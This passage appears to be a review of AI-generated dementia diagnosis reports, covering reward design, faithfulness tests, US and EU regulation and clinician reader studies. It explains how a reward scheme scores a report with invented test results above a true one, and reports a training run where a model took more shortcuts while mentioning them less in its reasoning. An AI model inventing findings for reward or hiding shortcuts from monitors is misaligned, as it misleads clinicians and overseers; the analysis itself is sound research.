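Everything in report A is true, while report B invents two test results and two impairments. Chen and colleagues don't publish how they divide credit between mentioning something and describing it, so this example splits it equally. It also assumes both reports get full marks for category and consistency, and ignores a small bonus for stating the stage of dementia.

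| Part of the reward | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 | 1 |
| Category | 1 | 1 |
| Biomarkers | 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.70 | 1 |
| Cognitive features | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.60 | 1 |
| NIA-AA score | 0.4 + 0.21 + 0.18 = 0.79 | 1 |
| Consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2.79 | 3.00 |

The false report scores higher. Report A gets half credit for each tau marker because it mentions them, and it could get full credit only if it included a made-up result. Adding the woman's hallucinations, the most important clue to a second disease, would not raise its score.

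The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each report with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average score from the report's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the model wrote two more reports that scored 2.50 and 2.31, the average would be 2.65 and the standard deviation about 0.26. Report A would get +0.5 and report B +1.3, so training would reinforce the false report more than twice as strongly. A separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from what it learned from the example reports, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove the incentive to write false reports.

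This incentive applies to most of the dataset. According to the EMAD supplement, only 24% of visits have a P-tau result and 24% have a total tau result. In the supplement, Chen and colleagues describe the biomarker score as checking status against clinical thresholds, but their printed formula doesn't include the patient's values. It counts how many of the listed phrases for "normal" and "abnormal" appear, so a report that called a marker both normal and abnormal would score higher than one that gave only the correct status. The code may do more than the formula shows. Still, this reward could explain the unsupported P-tau finding in AD-Reasoning's report on the 88-year-old woman. Similar mistakes in the example reports could also explain it.

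Other developers have tied rewards more closely to the patient's record. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (July 2026) bases part of the reward on whether the model correctly extracts nine facts about a patient with liver cancer, such as tumour size and the presence of metastases. *G-CARL* (August 2026) splits each answer about a medical report into separate claims, then checks whether each claim is relevant to the report and whether textbooks, drug information or guidelines support it. A claim about a P-tau result that isn't in the report should fail the relevance check.

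Even an accurate check of the final answer can miss a dangerous process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of a medication decision that is sound only if someone has first checked the patient's kidney function and allergies. Similarly, a system could diagnose Alzheimer's disease without asking about hallucinations and still be scored as fully correct if the patient happened to have none.

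### The entailment check

The consistency score comes from another language model, trained to determine whether one text follows from another. It takes the reasoning followed by the diagnosis and outputs 0 for a contradiction, 0.5 for weak or no support, and 1 for strong support. A report that described normal memory and full independence but concluded "Dementia" should score 0.

This model doesn't receive the patient's data, so it can't verify whether the reasoning is true. Report B gets full marks because dementia would follow from its claims if they were correct. The check also can't detect omissions. A report that left out the hallucinations would look more consistent with Alzheimer's disease than one that included them.

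It may even penalize good reports. Chen and colleagues give normal biomarkers followed by "Dementia" as an example of the inconsistency it should prevent, but a patient with Lewy body disease or strokes can have dementia with normal amyloid and tau. The penalty does little harm in AD-MultiSense, where dementia means Alzheimer's dementia, but would be a serious fault in a memory clinic.

### Results of training with rewards

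Chen and colleagues measured how the rewards changed EMAD's reports on people with either normal cognition or MCI.

| Measure | Before rewards | After rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All fields present | 85.3% | 99.1% |
| Consistent with NIA-AA criteria | 73.4% | 90.8% |
| Reasoning supports the diagnosis | 68.2% | 87.6% |
| Diagnosis correct | 91.3% | 92.8% |

The first three rows measure almost exactly what the rewards encourage, so large gains there are unsurprising. "Consistent with NIA-AA criteria" means that the biomarkers described in the report don't contradict its diagnosis, a much weaker standard than a neurologist would apply. The diagnosis improved by only 1.5 points. The rewards made the reports tidier and more coherent, but the table doesn't show whether more of their statements were true.

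AD-Reasoning was 93.3% accurate on the easier task of separating healthy people from those with any impairment. Chen and colleagues compared this with 82.4% for the best of four general medical models. Most of that gap came from training data, as the EMAD paper shows that the same general model reached 91.3%, two points below AD-Reasoning, after training on AD-MultiSense.

EMAD matches AD-Reasoning to two decimal places in accuracy, AUROC, sensitivity and specificity on this task. The two papers share a dataset and three authors, so one result shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the other.

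AD-Reasoning's reported sensitivity of 88.67% and specificity of 95.00% are also doubtful. Accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by the shares of impaired and healthy people in the test set. AD-Reasoning's figures imply that 26% of the people tested were impaired, while those for a version that used only clinical data imply 73%, although both versions should have had the same test set. Swapping AD-Reasoning's sensitivity and specificity changes its implied share to 74%, so the paper may have reversed them. If so, the system misses fewer impaired people and wrongly flags more healthy ones than the paper reports.

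EMAD was 89.4% accurate at distinguishing normal cognition, MCI and Alzheimer's dementia. This figure is not directly comparable with AD-CARE's 80.4% in ADNI, because EMAD was trained on other people from the same cohorts. When Chen and colleagues trained EMAD only on ADNI and tested it on the Australian cohort, it was 85.6% accurate.

### Linking sentences to data and brain regions

EMAD's grounding addresses a weakness that the rewards do not, by linking each sentence to an entry in the patient's data. The software converts the sentence and every entry into lists of numbers, then ranks the entries by how similar their lists are to the sentence's. Training makes the lists more similar for correct pairs and less similar for incorrect ones. The correct entry ranked first 42% of the time before this training and 65% afterwards. After training, it was among the top three 84% of the time.

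A neurologist who clicked on a sentence would therefore see the wrong entry first about a third of the time. The links are a useful shortcut for finding the data, but they aren't reliable enough to verify a report. Because a ranking always has a top entry, software that didn't require a minimum similarity would also link a sentence about an invented P-tau result to some entry, most likely the total tau result. That link could make the sentence look better supported than it was.

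If the entry concerns part of the brain, EMAD also outlines that part on the MRI scan. Chen and colleagues compared its outlines with ones that experts had drawn with the help of software, using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × shared volume / (volume of first outline + volume of second outline)

The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap. EMAD averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for a version given only the image, without the text. Two outlines of a hippocampus, each covering 3 millilitres, would score 0.82 if they shared 2.46 millilitres (4.92 / 6). Radiologists already know where the hippocampus is, so the link to the measured volume is more useful to them than the outline.

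Experts have to mark correct links by hand, which takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues therefore trained one model on the marked examples and a second to reproduce the first model's links in reports generated by EMAD. With a quarter of the marked examples, the second model put the correct entry in its top three 68% of the time, compared with 82% with all of them.

### Retrieving reference cases

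A system can also base a report on earlier patients' cases. Can, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *REMEMBER*, assembled 170 brain images from textbooks, medical papers and online collections, each with an expert-reviewed description. Their system finds the images most similar to a new patient's scan and combines them with the scan to predict the type of abnormality, the type of dementia and its severity. The report gives a confidence score for each prediction and lists the retrieved cases with their diagnoses, descriptions, similarity to the patient and weight in the prediction.

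The system's accuracy in distinguishing between no dementia, Alzheimer's disease and other dementia was 42% from the scan alone and 86% with retrieved cases. But the second version had also learned from labelled examples how to combine the evidence, so the improvement was not due to retrieval alone. In a fairer test on abnormality types, removing the retrieved cases lowered the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by only about three points.

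Can and colleagues used single slices from brain scans instead of whole scans, and they didn't use cognitive tests or biomarkers. Their system's report doesn't apply any diagnostic criteria. The cases the system retrieves can have a different diagnosis from the patient's, as the most heavily weighted case did in some of its errors.

### Checking the finished report

Some newer systems check the report after writing it. *DIASENTINEL* (August 2026), a paper on diabetes screening, describes a system that uses ordinary software to compare the report with the predicted risk, the numbers in the patient's record, the trends over time and the retrieved guideline passages. A language model then checks whether those passages support the recommendations. The system shows the clinician the result of each check but doesn't rewrite the report.

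A similar check on the 88-year-old woman's report would search her data for P-tau, find nothing and flag the sentence. This is simpler than training a model not to invent results, and it works the same way however the model wrote the report. It wouldn't detect a missing finding unless the developers also listed the findings every report must address, such as hallucinations and fluctuating alertness.

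*MedTRACE* (September 2026) checks evidence while still choosing a diagnosis. For each possible diagnosis, it classifies each piece of evidence as supporting, contradictory or insufficient. For Lewy body disease, the 76-year-old woman's hallucinations would count as supporting and her small hippocampus as insufficient. When there is too little evidence overall, the system can look for more if the expected information justifies running another tool.

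A guideline can also influence a report's wording more than its findings. In *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a classifier produces class probabilities and a Grad-CAM heat map from a heart tracing. A language model is then given these and a full interpretation guide, and writes the report. Its instructions are to treat the heat map as the main evidence and use the guide for "guideline-consistent phrasing". If the heat map highlighted the wrong part of the tracing, the report could describe the mistake in correct guideline language. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) likewise warns that models trained to follow guidelines can give fluent recommendations that are wrong or out of date.

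Newer dementia systems have begun to cover more diseases and handle missing data more carefully. *Dementia-Agents* (June 2026) converts records into text that preserves which entries are missing, sends it to five specialized models and combines their predictions into a stage and type of dementia. *Neurodegenerative Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge-enhanced Structural Reasoning* (November 2026) uses structured knowledge about each disease to choose between Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, frontotemporal dementia, two rarer movement disorders and normal cognition. This task is much more realistic than separating healthy people from those with MCI. But the options don't include dementia with Lewy bodies, so the system couldn't give the 76-year-old woman that diagnosis even if it took her hallucinations into account.

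## Whether a report shows how the model reached its conclusion

A language model can write a convincing explanation of its diagnosis whether or not the findings it cites influenced that diagnosis. A structured report can therefore describe the patient accurately but give a false account of how the model reached its conclusion.

### Correct, consistent and faithful

A report is correct if its findings and conclusion match the patient. It is consistent if the conclusion follows from the findings it lists, and faithful if the model actually used those findings to reach the conclusion. Three invented reports on the 76-year-old woman show that any one of these properties can fail while the other two hold.

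The first system never received her husband's account, and it diagnosed only Alzheimer's disease. That diagnosis follows from the findings the system lists, and the system did rely on them, but the diagnosis is wrong because she also has signs of Lewy body disease.

Another system concludes that she has dementia and lists only her small hippocampus and amyloid test result as evidence. The report is inconsistent because neither finding shows that she has lost her independence, which a dementia diagnosis requires. This is so even though she does have dementia, both findings are true, and the system did use them to reach its conclusion.

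The last report lists her memory scores, the bills and cooking that her husband has taken over, and her small hippocampus. It concludes that she has mild dementia, which is correct and follows from the findings. But the model would have given the same diagnosis to anyone with an MMSE score of 22, whatever the scan showed or the husband said. The report is therefore unfaithful to how the model reached its diagnosis, and a neurologist could not tell this from reading it.

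A neurologist can check a report's correctness against the patient's record and its consistency by reading it closely, but testing its faithfulness requires an experiment on the model. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about checklists for scoring AI reasoning, which "verify what is stated, not why it was stated". The word "faithful" can also mislead, because Chen and colleagues' EMAD paper calls reports "clinically faithful" when they follow the guideline and their reasoning supports the diagnosis, which is closer to consistency.

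### What the dementia ablations show

An ablation removes part of a system or its data and measures how the results change. Chen and colleagues ran one on AD-Reasoning for the task of separating healthy people from those with any impairment.

| Data given to the model | Accuracy | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scan only | 71.2% | 0.548 | 95.3% | 12.3% |
| Clinical data only | 88.8% | 0.827 | 96.9% | 67.4% |
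| Both | 93.3% | 0.918 | 88.7% | 95.0% |

The model was barely better than chance when given only the scan. It labeled nearly everyone impaired, including 88% of the healthy people. Judging from the figures in that row, about 71% of the people tested were impaired, so a program that labeled everyone impaired would have been about as accurate.

A sentence about atrophy may therefore contribute little to the conclusion it appears to support. AD-Reasoning's report on the 88-year-old woman begins with her "significant atrophy" and then cites her score of 20 on the MoCA. It omits the score of 1 in her data for Logical Memory, a story-recall test that ADNI uses in classifying participants as normal or as having MCI. That score could well have influenced the diagnosis more than the atrophy did.

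The ablation can't show whether this happened. It gives averages over many patients, and the scan may have mattered a great deal for some of them. Adding the scan to the clinical data also raised the AUROC from 0.827 to 0.918, so the scan does seem to improve the full model's performance. The model also receives the hippocampal volume in two forms, in the scan itself and as a measurement that the software enters as text. The table doesn't show whether the clinical-only version still received that text. If it did, the sentence about atrophy could matter even though the scan alone was nearly useless.

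The labels also give the clinical data an advantage over scans, because the cohorts' clinicians decided who was impaired largely from interviews and memory tests. Test scores should therefore predict the labels better than scans would, even for a model that read scans perfectly.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the NIA-AA guidance with IWG-2, an earlier version of the IWG criteria, and accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.9%. This small drop does not show whether the model used the guidance. The NIA-AA and IWG criteria disagree about who has Alzheimer's disease, but the task here is only to identify who is impaired. A model would therefore give nearly the same answers under both guidelines whether it followed them perfectly or ignored them.

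A better test would use people whom the two sets of criteria classify differently, such as the healthy 65-year-old man with an abnormal amyloid scan. It would also count how many answers changed, because two versions can be equally accurate but wrong about different people.

A more basic problem with the IWG-2 result is that its figures can't all be right. The paper gives a sensitivity of 90.1%, a specificity of 87.3% and an accuracy of 92.9%, but accuracy has to lie between sensitivity and specificity. The EMAD paper prints the same ablation results, so it doesn't show where the error is.

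In EMAD's training, adding the reward for consistency to the other two rewards raised the share of reports whose reasoning supported the diagnosis from 78.3% to 87.6%, but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. Developers can clearly make the reasoning agree with the diagnosis without changing the diagnosis much, though the reports from before that reward was added may just have described a sound process poorly.

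EMAD's links between sentences and data have a similar limitation. The software adds them after the model has written the sentences, so they show where to check a fact but not whether that fact affected the diagnosis.

### Changing one finding

The direct test of faithfulness is to change one finding in a patient's record, run the system again and compare the two reports. Assuming the 76-year-old woman's doctors have ruled out delirium, a faithful report on her should change as follows under the 2011 NIA-AA criteria.

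| Change to the record | Change in the findings | Change in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Husband reports no hallucinations or fluctuating alertness | No core features of Lewy body disease | "Possible" Alzheimer's dementia becomes "probable" |
| Amyloid blood test is normal | Abnormal result disappears | Alzheimer's disease becomes much less likely |
| Hippocampal volume is 3.3 millilitres, as expected for her age | Atrophy disappears | Same diagnosis, perhaps with less confidence |
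| She is left-handed instead of right-handed | None of importance | None |

Researchers have to check both the findings and the conclusion. If the hippocampus were changed to normal in the input, the diagnosis could reasonably stay the same, because the rest of the evidence still supports it. But if the report still described a small hippocampus, its text would not reflect the data. The change in handedness is a control, since a system that changed its diagnosis in response would be unstable rather than faithful.

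The published results for AD-Reasoning and EMAD don't include this test. The closest evidence comes from *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, in which Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited exam questions from four medical benchmarks and compared how 14 language models responded. Some edits reversed the severity of a condition or negated a symptom, while others changed the patient's age or sex.

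In one example, the original question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and the model Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. After the researchers replaced "acute" with "chronic", the model chose acetazolamide again, and its reasoning was still about acute mountain sickness.

Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected 72.9% of such edits. The failure is in the reasoning, which usually didn't reflect the edit, and not in the unchanged answers. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them.

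The figure of 72.9% probably overstates how unfaithful the reasoning was. Xu and colleagues counted an edit as ignored if the answer stayed the same and the reasoning didn't mention the new detail, even if that detail was irrelevant. A doctor answering a question about a broken wrist might also not mention that the patient was now 60 instead of 40. The figure was similar (74.3%) when a language model judged the reasoning by its meaning instead of its exact words, but this doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant details.

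A low rate on this measure isn't always good, either. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but it answered only 24% of the original questions correctly. It often changed its answer when the question was edited, but not in a way that a doctor would find useful.

### Changing the written reasoning

Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning while keeping the patient's data the same. A language model's next words can depend on both the original data and the text it has already written. AD-Reasoning writes its reasoning before its diagnosis, so the reasoning could influence the diagnosis, but the model could also reach the diagnosis from the patient's data alone.

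Xu and colleagues deleted, reordered or falsified steps in the models' reasoning and let the models continue from there. These changes typically did not affect accuracy. The models were also no less accurate when asked for an answer without reasoning.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi et al., 2026) tested closed-source models on 100 medical exam questions by removing reasoning steps one at a time. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removing a step improved answers about as often as it made them worse. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which covered 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time.

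The reasoning may still have been useful despite these results, because several steps can support the same answer. If a report cites both an MMSE score of 22 and poor word recall, removing either still leaves evidence of impairment. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* distinguishes between "scaffolding", where reasoning makes answers more accurate but no particular step is essential, and "decoration", where no step is essential and reasoning doesn't make answers more accurate. The reasoning of the models that Xu and colleagues tested seems closer to decoration, since the models did just as well without it.

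Editing a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes can also wrongly suggest that the reasoning affects the answer. The model might change its answer because it defers to whatever text it receives, even if its own reasoning would normally have had no effect. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) points out that earlier tests of this kind did not control for such deference, and describes this as a particular problem for medical models that work with images.

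It's unclear how far this applies to dementia reports. Exam questions are short and have fixed answers, and most of the models Xu and colleagues tested were small. They also tested GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are now old, but only the models' answers, because the reasoning text was unavailable. The results probably apply better to AD-Reasoning and EMAD, which use a one-billion-parameter model from the same Llama family, than to a system built on a current frontier model.

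### Training can make reasoning less informative

Training a model on its written reasoning can also make that reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

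If the 26% increase refers to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring only the written reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts mentioned and thought the problem was shrinking.

This was a small run that did not produce any model Google released, and it did not involve diagnosis. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause.

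The rewards for AD-Reasoning and EMAD also score the written reasoning. They encourage guideline terms instead of penalizing the model for what it admits, so their effect could differ. The risk would be clearer if a developer penalized reports for citing something that shouldn't affect a diagnosis, such as which hospital the patient attended. The model might stop using that information, or it might keep using it without mentioning it.

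### Computing the conclusion from the findings

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a system that computes its conclusion from the findings. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts a list of findings that clinicians would recognize, and a second part receives only that list and predicts the diagnosis. A simple version for dementia might use this score:

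score = −3 + 1.5 × memory loss + 1 × small hippocampus + 3 × abnormal amyloid − 2.5 × Lewy body features

Each finding is coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The probability that Alzheimer's disease is the main cause of the patient's symptoms is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)).

If the system misses the 76-year-old woman's hallucinations, her score is −3 + 1.5 + 1 + 3, or 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92. Her neurologist can correct the Lewy body entry from 0 to 1, which lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 0.50. The neurologist can see exactly how much each finding matters, and researchers don't need an experiment to find out whether changing one would affect the conclusion.

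Segmentation-first models do something similar with images. In 2018, Google DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London published a system for retinal scans in which one network divides the scan into tissue types, such as retinal layers and pockets of fluid. A second network uses only the resulting map to suggest diagnoses and how urgently the patient needs a specialist. An eye doctor can compare the map with the scan, but can't see how the second network weighs what is on the map.

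A decision tree shows more of how it reached its conclusion, because it calculates the result by following rules that a clinician can read. It might first check whether the patient needs help with daily affairs, then whether amyloid is abnormal, then whether there are Lewy body features.

AD-CARE falls between these designs and a model that writes its reasoning freely. Its language model works from measured brain volumes instead of interpreting the scan, which limits the information it can use. But nothing forces it to give each measurement the weight that the report implies. Researchers could test this fairly easily by changing a tool's output and rerunning the last step.

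These designs require someone to decide in advance which findings matter, and a model with no entry for hallucinations can't take them into account. Experts may have to mark the findings in every training case. For ten findings, the 10,378 visits in AD-MultiSense would require more than 100,000 entries, although software could fill in those that come from measurements. The model may also be less accurate, because it can't use patterns in the scan that aren't on the list of findings.

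Hard cut-offs are also a problem with decision trees. A few new training cases can change an early branch and everything below it, and a tree large enough to match a deep network may be too long for anyone to read.

Concept bottleneck models can also be unfaithful, because of leakage. The first part of the network usually gives each finding a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and the exact value can carry information beyond that finding. This is different from data leakage between training and test cases.

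Suppose that nearly all the training patients from one hospital had Alzheimer's disease. The network might learn to give "small hippocampus" a value of 0.89 for patients from that hospital and 0.81 for similar patients elsewhere. If the second part of the network gives this finding a weight of 20, the difference of 0.08 adds 1.6 to the score and multiplies the predicted odds of Alzheimer's disease by about five. The report would list "small hippocampus" for both patients without showing that the hospital had affected the score.

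Rounding every value to 0 or 1 removes most of the hidden information, but brings back the hard cut-offs. Developers can also train the two parts separately, so that the first part learns only to match the experts' findings and its training does not encourage it to pass on anything else.

### The case for settling for reviewability

A clinician could argue that how the model reached its conclusion matters little if the report lets someone check that conclusion independently. Doctors already treat each other this way. A junior doctor may diagnose Lewy body disease on a hunch and then write a letter giving the textbook reasons. The consultant examines the patient and decides whether those reasons hold, without trying to reconstruct the hunch.

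This is a strong argument for decisions about individual patients. A neurologist can find the unsupported P-tau result in the 88-year-old woman's report by looking at the patient's data, without knowing anything about the model. If the model's diagnosis were wrong, an accurate account of how it was reached would be less useful to the neurologist than a report listing the evidence against that diagnosis.

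Checking a report's findings is less likely to be enough when the evidence is balanced. The findings for the 76-year-old woman fit both Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body disease as the main cause of her symptoms. If a report favours Alzheimer's disease, the neurologist can confirm every finding and still not know why the system chose it. The system may have relied on her amyloid result, or it may have favoured Alzheimer's disease because most of its training patients had it. Only a faithful report would show which, and the neurologist should give the system's opinion much less weight if the reason was the mix of training patients.

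Developers and hospitals also need to know what a model relies on, because that helps predict where it will fail. A model that depends on a particular scanner might produce reports that look fine until the hospital replaces the scanner. A report that doesn't reflect how the model reached its conclusion can still be a reasonable aid for a clinician who has time to check it, but it's poor evidence that the model will work elsewhere.

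### Independent review in US law

US law uses a standard close to reviewability. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that one of its purposes must be to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

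FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is not legally binding. It dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced the 6 January version, which had replaced guidance from 2022.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the required data and describing in plain language how they built and tested the software. It also recommends that the output include relevant patient information and flag missing or corrupted data. In one example, the software shows how a patient's data match the criteria in a practice guideline, and FDA suggests identifying guidelines by date or version. A good structured report would contain much of this information, but a single-label output such as "Alzheimer's disease dementia, 0.86" contains almost none.

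The guidance is less clear about faithfulness. The "basis" for a recommendation would naturally mean what produced it, and FDA wants users to understand how the software's logic applied to the patient. But FDA doesn't recommend testing whether the stated reasons affected the conclusion, so a developer could probably follow all of its recommendations even if some of the reasons in the report had no effect.

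Meeting the fourth criterion would not exempt the dementia systems, because the first criterion excludes any software that analyses a medical image. AD-CARE, AD-Reasoning and EMAD would therefore be devices subject to FDA oversight if their makers sold them for clinical use in the United States. In one of its examples, FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that summarizes a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis based on guidelines, provided that a professional reviews and finalizes the result. FDA will regulate the software if it measures the image itself.

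### Single recommendations

The third criterion is more directly relevant to single-label outputs. It covers software that supports or provides recommendations, which FDA interprets as offering options rather than one specific diagnosis or instruction. Under the 2026 guidance, however, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

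For diagnosis, FDA's example is software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest several possible diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A text-only system that gave the 76-year-old woman the single diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease would probably fall outside this exception, because Lewy body disease is a real possibility in her case. The same output might be acceptable for a patient in whom the alternatives were highly improbable.

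Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law and has only chosen not to enforce it in these cases. It also points out that the guidance doesn't explain how developers should decide when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. A developer could justify leaving out the alternatives only if the system had assessed them, so even a developer showing only one label would need something like the evidence for and against that a structured report contains.

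FDA also limits the fourth criterion to decisions that aren't urgent, because a clinician in a hurry may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Most dementia diagnoses would meet this condition, although short appointments at a memory clinic might not leave much time for review either.

### Transparency and oversight in the EU

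The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.

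These duties don't yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Neither article prescribes a structured report or a test of faithfulness, so a provider could try to comply with a label, clear instructions and evidence of the system's accuracy for different groups of patients.

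## Reader studies in dementia

Only reader studies can show whether a report helps clinicians diagnose dementia. Five studies published between 2021 and 2026 compare clinicians' assessments with and without help from software. The main results in all five were at least slightly better with the software. None has a label-only arm, so they can't show whether a full report is better than a diagnosis or risk score alone.

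### Measurements without a diagnosis

The earliest of the five studies tested a report that contained measurements but no diagnosis. Pemberton, Goodkin and colleagues (2021), in *Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia*, used software to measure the grey matter in each region of the brain. Their "QReport" gave each volume as a percentile relative to 461 healthy people, adjusted for age, sex and head size. A circular chart coloured the regions from green (high percentile) to red (low).

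The nine raters were three consultant neuroradiologists, three registrars (doctors training in the specialty) and three image analysts with no clinical role. They assessed 45 scans: 16 from people with Alzheimer's disease, 14 from people with frontotemporal dementia and 15 from people who had gone to the clinic with memory concerns but whose results were normal. Each rater saw every scan once with the report and once without it, in random order, and knew only the person's age and sex. They first judged whether the brain had lost more volume than is normal for the person's age. If they thought it had, they chose between the two diseases.

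| Detecting volume loss | Without report | With report | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71.5% | 82.2% | 0.015 |
| Specificity | 78.5% | 72.3% | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 73.8% | 79.0% | 0.15 |

Only the rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. With the report, the average rater recognized about three more of the 30 patients and wrongly flagged about one more of the 15 healthy people. This improved accuracy because two thirds of the scans came from patients. If sensitivity and specificity changed by the same amounts in other settings, the report would lower accuracy where patients made up less than about 37% of the scans. The drop in specificity may have been chance, but 15 healthy people are too few to rule out a real drop.

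The raters were also more confident with the report, whether they were right or wrong. Their confidence rose even when they wrongly called a healthy person's scan abnormal.

With the report, the consultants' accuracy rose significantly, from 71% to 80%, while the registrars' stayed at about 77%. Pemberton and colleagues suggest that readers need experience to benefit fully from the report. But each group had only three people, and one registrar accounts for most of the difference. That registrar's agreement with the true diagnosis, corrected for chance, fell from 0.46 to 0.21 with the report, while the other two improved slightly. In an earlier study by Chagué and colleagues, which used colour-coded maps from a machine learning model, junior radiologists improved and senior ones did not.

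The report did less to help raters name the disease. They correctly identified 65% of Alzheimer's cases with it and 58% without it, and 44% of frontotemporal cases compared with 39%. Neither increase was significant.

Since the QReport gave no diagnosis, the raters couldn't have improved by copying one. This makes the study better evidence for the value of findings than a test of a report with a conclusion would be. However, when the question is whether a brain has lost volume, a chart full of red nearly gives the answer.

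Companies were already selling similar reports. Pemberton, Zaki and colleagues (2021), in *Technical and clinical validation of commercial automated volumetric MRI tools*, identified 17 products cleared for use in Europe or the United States. As of March 2021, only four had published clinical validation in dementia.

In *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe*, Persson, Rhodius‐Meester and colleagues (2025) tested NeuroQuant, a commercial software product, on 366 patients from a memory clinic in Oslo. Of these, 201 had dementia, 86 had MCI and 79 had subjective cognitive decline. Two experienced neuroradiologists graded shrinkage around the hippocampus from 0 to 4. For about half the patients, they also saw one number from the software, the patient's hippocampal volume percentile for their age and sex.

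Each radiologist assessed each patient only once, so neither could remember a case from an earlier reading. The first assessed 190 patients without the percentile and then 176 with it, and the second did the reverse. Any difference in how strictly the two graded should therefore largely cancel out. The study had only two radiologists, so the results may not apply to others.

| AUROC | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with percentile | Percentile alone |
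|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia or subjective decline | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Alzheimer's or another cause | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The radiologists did not improve significantly with the percentile, and the percentile alone separated dementia from subjective decline significantly better than the radiologists did with its help. They may have given the software too little weight, as radiologists reading chest X-rays did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. But their task was to grade what they saw on the scan, not to estimate the chance of dementia, so a radiologist who kept to the visual scale was doing it correctly. The scale is also coarse, since averaging the left and right grades gives only nine possible values, and AUROC counts a tie between two patients as half right.

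None of the three methods was good at telling Alzheimer's disease from other causes, which is unsurprising because several diseases shrink the hippocampus. Persson and colleagues excluded patients with mixed causes, who would have been even harder to classify. A single accurate finding can help show that something is wrong, but a clinician needs other kinds of evidence to work out the cause.

### Averaging a neurologist's score with a model's

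Xue and colleagues trained and tested their model on data from 51,269 people in nine cohorts, including medical histories, medications, cognitive tests and MRI scans. The model gives probabilities for normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, and a separate probability for each of ten causes of dementia, including Lewy body disease, normal pressure hydrocephalus and psychiatric illness.

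The researchers randomly hid inputs during training so that the model would learn to work with incomplete records. Its average AUROC for stage was 0.91 in ADNI, which lacked about 69% of the inputs available in the main cohort, but only 0.68 in the Framingham Heart Study, which lacked 94% of them.

The model's AUROC was 0.96 when pooled across all ten causes. For pairs of diseases in the same patient, it averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. So the model was much less reliable than the pooled figure suggests for patients like the 76-year-old woman, who may have both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease.

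Twelve neurologists reviewed 100 cases and gave each possible diagnosis a confidence score from 0 to 100. To produce AI "augmented" assessments, Xue and colleagues averaged each neurologist's score with the model's probability. If a neurologist gave Lewy body disease a score of 30 and the model gave it 0.90, the "augmented" score was 60. The neurologists did not reassess the cases with the model's help. Xue and colleagues report that the "augmented" assessments had an AUROC 26.25% higher than the neurologists' own.

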